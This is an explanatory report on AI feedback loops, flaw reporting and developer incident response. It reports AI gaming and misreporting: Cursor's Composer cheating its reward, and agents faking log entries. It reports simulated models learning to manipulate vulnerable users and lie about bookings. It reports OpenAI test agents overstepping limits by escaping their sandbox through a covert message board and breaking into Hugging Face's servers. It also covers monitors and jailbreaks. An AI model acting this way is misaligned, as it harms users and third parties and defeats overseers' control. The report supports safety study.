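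Cursor gets feedback from programmers when they keep or delete an edit. In live tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and its post does not give the size of the tests.

Composer also learned two ways to cheat. The training system originally discarded attempts that contained a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to discover, because they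 want their work done and will complain. This seems more likely to be true of code that fails to run than of bad advice that sounds kind.

Other researchers have tried to learn from what users write after a model responds. Most of this work uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify the messages and found that 26.5% retried a request and gave feedback, and 1.25% were praise. *WildReward* (2026) also analyzed WildChat and found that about 82% of follow-up messages expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. The estimates differ partly because Jin and colleagues also count implicit feedback, such as added detail in a repeated request.

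Jin and colleagues asked a model to rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in line with the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. In a separate test on mathematical errors, simulated users pointed out which step looked wrong, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8. A second method used each person's past conversations to predict which answers that person would like. Both methods made the model better at following instructions and suiting individual users, but only if the researchers filtered out poor feedback. One weakness is that they replaced ChatGPT's original answers with ones from a Llama model, so the users' comments were about different text.

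Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results. They had a stronger model rewrite answers to address users' criticism, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, the small model Vicuna-7B improved from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, it fell from 26.0 to 23.4. When they trained it instead on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests, without any feedback, its WildBench score rose to 28.7. Training on the stronger model's answers helped, but using the criticism to produce them made the training less effective for difficult tasks. It may have taught Vicuna to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request is already precise.

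Users also give some feedback that a developer should not follow. Liu and colleagues found people praising a model after it agreed to break its own rules, and *WildReward* describes users who complained when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled, so such feedback would barely affect an average score, but a model that learns the wrong lesson from these conversations could do the most damage.

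### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

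The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is the same mechanism as in the business-plan example.

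OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have contributed. It published neither the weights nor the result of training the same model without the votes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the votes mattered. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with the later explanation but much less specific.

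Before the release, the model passed OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety checks that could block a launch focused on harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the expert testers' impressions, which it has since called the wrong decision.

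The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured votes, preferences between answers and how much people used the chatbot. The company had just trained the model to earn better votes, so better votes were weak evidence that the model had improved. A useful check would have measured something that flattery cannot raise, such as how often the model corrects a user's mistake.

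OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update. Users' reactions had contributed to the fault, but their feedback also helped to reveal it. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

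- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to the impressions of expert testers
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction

The last promise is the hardest to keep, because votes miss harm that appears later.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

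Six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users, which is worse than flattery. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then let it talk to the simulated users again.

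They tested four situations:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs or stealing. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users wanted to book a ticket and the booking system failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, the model learned to leave out the dangers and nudge them towards it.
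- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that a harmful answer could win a good rating. This is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding this way. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. This was the best strategy for earning good ratings because it pleased both groups.

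Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain only about ten with them, and an average score would hardly change. A model trained with that share of vulnerable users did no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy, first mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved scores on the public tests. A developer that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked. A likely explanation is that the examples taught the model how to answer typical safety questions, while it still earned good ratings for manipulating the vulnerable users.

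The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking experiment, the model stopped lying about tickets but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This was harder for the second model to identify as harmful. In the therapy and political experiments, the second model removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the trained model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

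The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they concede that the setup for advice about harmful actions was unrealistic. Many user descriptions also made it obvious who was gullible, although the researchers report that the effect did not depend on this. They saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely that is in a commercial chatbot.

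Later evidence from real users supports parts of the argument. The repeated goodbyes at Meta and the broken commands at Cursor show that models trained on live reactions do learn to exploit the reward. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave unusually many thumbs-ups to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. They also examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, this model still sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions, and it did not reliably discourage such answers.

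Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for harm was generally greater when users showed signs of vulnerability. This does not mean that Claude had learned to target them, because vulnerable people may ask for different things. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but changes in who submits ratings may explain part of the rise. Neither finding shows a commercial model doing what the simulated one did.

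### Turning known failures into tests

Developers can also use failures to improve a model without rewarding it for popular responses. They can collect cases in which it responded badly, have experts define a good response, and train and test the model on that definition. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for conversations with people in distress. The company defines the harm, measures it with tests and real conversations, checks the definitions with outside experts, corrects the model or product, and measures again. It doesn't say how many of the failures it learned about from complaints.

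More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing model answers or rating ChatGPT's responses. The company then compared the GPT-5 version released on 3 October 2025 with older models in three ways:

| Subject | Undesired responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable responses in automated tests, August to October |
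|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | −65% | −39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | −80% | −42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but OpenAI organised all of them. It defined a good response with advice from clinicians and graded the automated tests with its own software, and the clinicians who rated answers belonged to a network it had built.

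The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any other model would look better on them. The figures from real use avoid this problem, but the relevant conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warns that small changes in method can greatly affect such numbers. The figure for suicide and self-harm also covers a period in which the company introduced other safeguards, so retraining may not account for all of the improvement.

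The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive, because people with relevant training judged more than 1,800 responses. But they agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, and random guessing would produce 50% agreement. They compared the October model with GPT-4o, so their ratings do not show how much better it was than the August model. None of the three measures shows whether the people in these conversations were better off afterwards.

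A correction can also make something else worse. In the addendum, OpenAI reports that the October model did better in most other categories of prohibited content but slightly worse on extremism, with acceptable answers falling from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The addendum gives no margins of error, so these changes may be due to chance. In later work on risks that emerge only gradually, OpenAI tried giving ChatGPT "safety summaries" and checked whether they also affected ordinary conversations. In the company's internal tests, everyday answers stayed about as good, and users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

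## How can researchers and the public report flaws and harms?

Rating buttons and support tickets are for a product's users, so they are of little use to a researcher who has found a way to make a model leak private data, or to someone harmed by a system that another person was using. Researchers can report a flaw to the developer, sometimes for a reward. Anyone can report a harm to an independent database, and some academics want to pool complaints about a single system and search them for patterns. These routes are newer and less reliable than their equivalents in software security.

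### Why an AI flaw is harder to report than a software bug

Over about 30 years, software companies and security researchers have developed *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The finder reports a weakness privately, and the company gets time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar process for machine-learning models that would cover more than security. The original process suits AI models poorly, partly because their answers vary. A software bug usually recurs when somebody repeats the same steps, but a model may give a dangerous answer only once in 20 attempts on average. A developer that repeats the question 20 times then has a 36% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer.

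A good report has to include how often the failure occurs, which takes many attempts to measure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in which the organisers gave participants a document on the model's intended use, asked for statistically valid reports, and had an independent panel settle disputes. Outside such exercises, a developer can change its model without telling anyone, and the person who found a failure may then be unable to reproduce it.

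One flaw can also affect several developers' models. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, sometimes works on other companies' models, so whoever finds one has to warn each company separately.

Finally, some AI vulnerabilities may be impossible to patch, but coordinated disclosure relies on keeping a weakness secret until the company has fixed it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports on an expert workshop where participants discussed whether coordinated disclosure can work in such cases. Retraining may make a failure rarer without eliminating it, so the finder must choose between staying silent indefinitely and publishing a method that still works. Several participants added that AI vulnerabilities attract so much attention that some organisations may prefer not to look for them.

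### Where to send a report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

Most forms asked for the name of the model but not for its version or how the user accessed it. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through a direct connection for businesses, and inside other companies' products. Anthropic needs to know which of these failed. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

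The researchers then built a form of their own, also called FLARE-AI. It draws on a 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, that included a worksheet for reporting flaws and argued for a broad definition of a flaw. The new form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the report and explains which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough reporter can fill in about 30, including details that help a developer reproduce and prioritise the problem. The software then produces a file in a standard format and suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should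 receive it, though the reporter decides where it goes.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres to distribute flaw reports. Organisations would subscribe to tags, so Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3" and a government agency every report about cybersecurity. A centre could also notice when ten reports to ten companies describe the same flaw. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which gives attackers less to steal but also keeps its operators from seeing such patterns across reports.

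Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team clarified confusing terms and added missing options. It is still unclear whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several of its designers work for organisations that could receive the reports, including Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That may help with adoption, but the form does not oblige anyone to act on a report.

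### What bug bounties pay for

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for finding flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% ran a bounty, while 36% had no public reporting route. Only 18% mentioned AI risks, although the share was 48% among companies that provide models.

The researchers counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular AI flaws:

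| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile text that takes control of a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to pay for flaws that threaten data or their own property. Their stated reasons for excluding other flaws included that the behaviour was expected, had no clear effect on security or could not be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who uses it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Paying for every wrong answer would also be too expensive. But Piao and colleagues found that most publicly recorded AI incidents concern the safety of a model's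 content, which the bounties often exclude.

Their data end in August 2025, and OpenAI has since added a bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* lists three areas: agents (models that take actions for their users, such as browsing the web), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and threats to accounts and the platform. An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule excludes an attack that succeeds one time in five, which could still hurt many people if someone used it widely. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500.

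OpenAI's *safety bug bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find online. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that the company covers some more serious jailbreaks in private campaigns. The best-paid campaign is OpenAI's *bio bug bounty*, now a continuing private programme. It offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biosafety test on GPT-5.6.

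Other developers set similar limits. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content to other channels. Anthropic's bounty for model safety is open only to invited researchers. Microsoft also runs an AI bounty, and Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts reports about any company's models.

The shop chatbot that recommended mixing bleach with limescale remover doesn't fit neatly into any of OpenAI's categories. The customer asked an innocent question, so there was no jailbreak or attacker. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws that directly harm users and have a specific remedy, but it decides case by case, so a researcher could not count on being paid.

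### Protection for researchers

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often means asking it for things that its terms of service forbid. The developer may then suspend the researcher's account or threaten legal action. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish research or reporting done in good faith.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that researchers could lose their accounts when developers enforced their terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. They also warned that the existing safe harbours might be too weak to keep fear of legal action from deterring research. Piao and colleagues later found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. They counted clauses, so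 their figures do not show whether companies honour these safe harbours or whether the safe harbours also protect researchers' accounts.

A company's safe harbour covers only its own systems. A researcher who tests one jailbreak on five developers' models needs protection from all five, and may abandon the work if one developer's protection is too weak. A company also cannot exempt anyone from criminal law, which is why FLARE-AI turns away reports involving child abuse material. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends extending safe harbour to anyone who tests AI models and follows agreed good-faith rules, which would be simpler for researchers than a separate policy at each company.

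### Finding a pattern across many reports

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish than in English, a pattern that no single complaint would reveal.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a system in which people report their experiences with a particular AI product, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action, such as reverting to an earlier version of the model. The administrator could be the developer, a deployer or an outside body. A developer can act fastest but may ignore or hide the findings. An outside body is more independent, but it cannot change the product and may struggle to fund the work.

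The paper's main model is VAERS, the US database of health problems that people report after vaccination. Officials search it for problems that are reported unusually often. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. According to the paper, there is no known enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, and no known public system for AI that combines reports in this way and is in mainstream use.

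Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, supply a statistical method. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users:

$$\frac{\text{share of reports}}{\text{share of users}} = \text{relative harm} \times \text{relative reporting}$$

Relative harm is how often the group suffers harm compared with the average user. Relative reporting is how many reports the group sends for each harm compared with the average. If the ratio on the left is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then relative harm is at least β/b.

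In an invented example, 20% of the chatbot's users write in Spanish, but they send 430 of the first 1,000 reports. The ratio is 2.15, though some of that could be luck. The administrator therefore tests whether the true ratio exceeds a chosen level, here β = 1.75. In one version of the test, the number of reports from the group must reach:

$$t\beta\mu + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\left(\frac{k\,(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}\right)}$$

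Here t is the total number of reports, μ is the group's share of users, k is the number of groups tested, and α is the acceptable risk of any false alarm. With ten groups and a 5% risk, the first part of the formula is 350 and the second part, a safety margin, is 73. The test flags Spanish speakers because their 430 reports exceed the total of 423. After 500 reports, the same proportion would have been 215 reports from Spanish speakers, fewer than the 227 required. Because of the margin, the administrator can check after every new report without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

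If Spanish speakers send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

Dai and colleagues tried the method on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2, three versions of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in February or March 2021, after 34 to 69 reports. Studies published later confirmed the risk to young men. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for. VAERS also receives compulsory reports from health workers and vaccine manufacturers, whereas the proposed AI system would depend on voluntary reports.

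### How the numbers can mislead

False reports can trigger an alarm if enough people send them. Suppose Spanish speakers suffer no extra harm and send 200 of 1,000 reports. If a campaign adds 400 false reports in Spanish, the group's share rises to 600 of 1,400, enough for the test to flag it. An administrator can guard against this by asking for the conversation behind each report and checking a sample of reports. The test can also allow for some false reporting, but only if the administrator can estimate how common it is. In the vaccine example, Dai and colleagues had to assume a limit that they could not check from the reports.

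Uneven reporting can also hide a group's higher rate of harm. If a group suffers twice the average harm but sends half as many reports per harm, its share of the reports will look normal. A form available only in English could easily cause this kind of underreporting. Estimating how readily different groups report harm is a separate research problem that requires evidence beyond the reports themselves.

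The test also requires data on who uses the product. For vaccines, a US government survey supplied this, although Dai and colleagues still had to estimate the size of groups such as teenage boys from separate figures for age and sex. For a chatbot, often only the developer or the deployer has comparable records. If Spanish speakers are actually 35% of the users in the invented example, the ratio falls from 2.15 to 1.23 and most of the apparent problem disappears. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that the developers they studied shared no information about usage trends. Developers could make such tests possible by publishing usage totals by language and product, without revealing any conversations.

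Even with perfect data, the test detects only harm that falls more heavily on one group. If the bleach advice is equally common in every language, no group will stand out, and the administrator will notice the advice only by reading the reports or sorting them by subject.

### Public incident databases

Independent databases collect harms from many AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe three that differ in what they record and how they classify it:

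| Database | Cases | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment | Several schemes side by side, covering causes and harms |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause or could cause harm, including controversies | Its own categories of harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Cases from the AI Incident Database | Cause, intention and timing, plus seven areas of risk divided into 24 smaller ones |

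The first two accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. Its editors review each submission. They host several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same case differently. Nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database. The MIT tracker labels the same cases, so its agreement with the database is not independent confirmation.

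Most entries describe news events, so the databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong but much less useful for diagnosing a particular model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* gives the example of an entry about police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, and the entry describes no specific error that a developer could correct. A bad answer that never reaches the news will probably be missing from the databases unless somebody submits it.

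It is hard to tell whether developers act on these cases. Sidhu and colleagues write that the databases put outside pressure on AI companies, but this does not show that the companies fixed the problems. A developer named in a newspaper has usually heard about the problem before the database records it, and has no obligation to say what prompted a change. Longpre and colleagues also found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC coordinates its reports with other organisations, so a person who wants a problem fixed should contact the developer as well.

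### Models that anyone can download

Outside reports matter most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer never receives these users' conversations, so it cannot search them for problems. Users may also retrain the model or remove its safeguards, in which case a useful report has to identify both the modified version and the original.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting rules should not depend on how much computing power went into training a model, and they criticise New York's RAISE Act for taking that approach. A smaller model can do serious damage when it runs an agent with access to other software. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026,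 people were also downloading hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business operations.

Matias and Zhang want the rules to account for how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. They call for reports from the whole supply chain, including businesses that adapt and deploy a model. They also want common standards for reporting and investigating incidents, a cheaper reporting process and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

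There is a strong case for looking beyond the largest developers, because developers cannot report misuse they cannot see. The worm was a research demonstration, though, so it shows what open models can do, but not how often criminals use them this way. Reports would also be hard to collect, because victims of such a worm might never learn which model was behind it and attackers would have no reason to say. Companies that host models or make tools for agents are better placed to notice misuse, but they would have to keep their own records of what each agent did. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, so an agent's own account may not be reliable.

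## What do developers do when their own models misbehave?

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 involved no users. Developers train and test their models as agents, which can run code and use other software, and these agents sometimes do things nobody intended. A developer should be able to deal with these failures faster than any others, because it holds the records, controls the computers and does not need a deployer to pass on a complaint. But when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible.

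### Who can raise an alarm

OpenAI handles these events under an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitors, employees and users can raise an alarm, and a response team then assesses the cause and extent of the problem and contains it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists investigations of serious incidents as evidence for later risk assessments.

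Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor is a second model that reads this text and a record of the first model's actions, looking for signs of cheating or deception. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of records from OpenAI's internal coding agents and flagged problems within 30 minutes. The monitor reportedly identified all the incidents employees had raised, although this comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

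Monitoring also helps only where it is in use. OpenAI's monitors covered most internal coding work and many training runs, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The tests measured how well models could hack. OpenAI gave its agents tasks from a set of 898 called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

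Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared internal software store and found a way through it to the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for anything that might help. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of some of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

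OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
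| 5 July | The software store had failed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | Took the store offline, saved its contents, cancelled the agents' passwords and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity in the software store | Investigated, and began to stop the tests |

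On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it had caused the break-in, because Hugging Face had already cancelled some of the passwords while responding to the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

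People or software noticed something wrong in May, June and early July, but triage failed each time, so detection was not the main problem. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, yet OpenAI reports that its existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later. A research team may see a message board as odd model behaviour while a security team sees a fault in a software store, and neither description sounds like an emergency until someone combines them.

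### Why the first repair failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's security team blocked the known weaknesses in the software store and reported them to JFrog, which makes the store. Rebuilding the store also erased the message board. The agents had a new message board and internet access by 8 July, one day after testing resumed.

The team had repaired the software but not the model. OpenAI later found that the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. In one of the model's training runs, complex cheating became more common and training rewarded it, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the tests. Closing one route could not remove that tendency. Before restarting, it would have been useful to test whether the agents still tried to contact each other or get around their restrictions, as well as whether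 the old method still worked.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it saved

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut most of the connections between its research computers and the internet. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked away the weights. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that staff had found still running. Large developers keep many saved versions of a model, so an order to stop one is fully effective only if the company knows where all its copies are.

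OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and later worked with JFrog to reproduce and fix the faults. OpenAI also notified EU authorities. California officials judged that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Investigators also needed reliable records, but the agents could have changed some of them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it by 19 July. The outside investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. They also estimated that over 7% of the agents' activity records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

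### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

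The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden codes, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The difference matters for choosing a fix. Keeping answers out of reach might help if the agents were mainly looking for answers, but agents trying to fool the scorer could keep looking for weaknesses even after they had the right answer. OpenAI's report also describes agents doing this.

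Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them much more. They ended up with about 1,300 activity records, many millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, which could make bad behaviour look more innocent. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

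OpenAI also chose the questions and dates, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

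The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, why the safeguards failed, how well OpenAI investigated or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike worked as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why the warnings failed and what would prevent a repeat.

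METR wants future investigations to go further by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and testing whether the developer's planned measures address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and thought legislators should consider compelling OpenAI to do so if it does not. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important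 questions open because of their limited scope.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's main organisational change is to make pausing the default when staff are unsure about a severe alert. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had left the test running because they saw no need to stop it.

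OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. Its most capable models now have to run under a chain-of-thought monitor whenever they use tools in training or testing.

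OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is an easy test, because the engineers had already improved the monitors using what they knew about the agents' behaviour. The next group of agents may do something else. An early alert also prevents a break-in only if the person who receives it acts, and OpenAI's staff had ignored or underestimated several earlier warnings.

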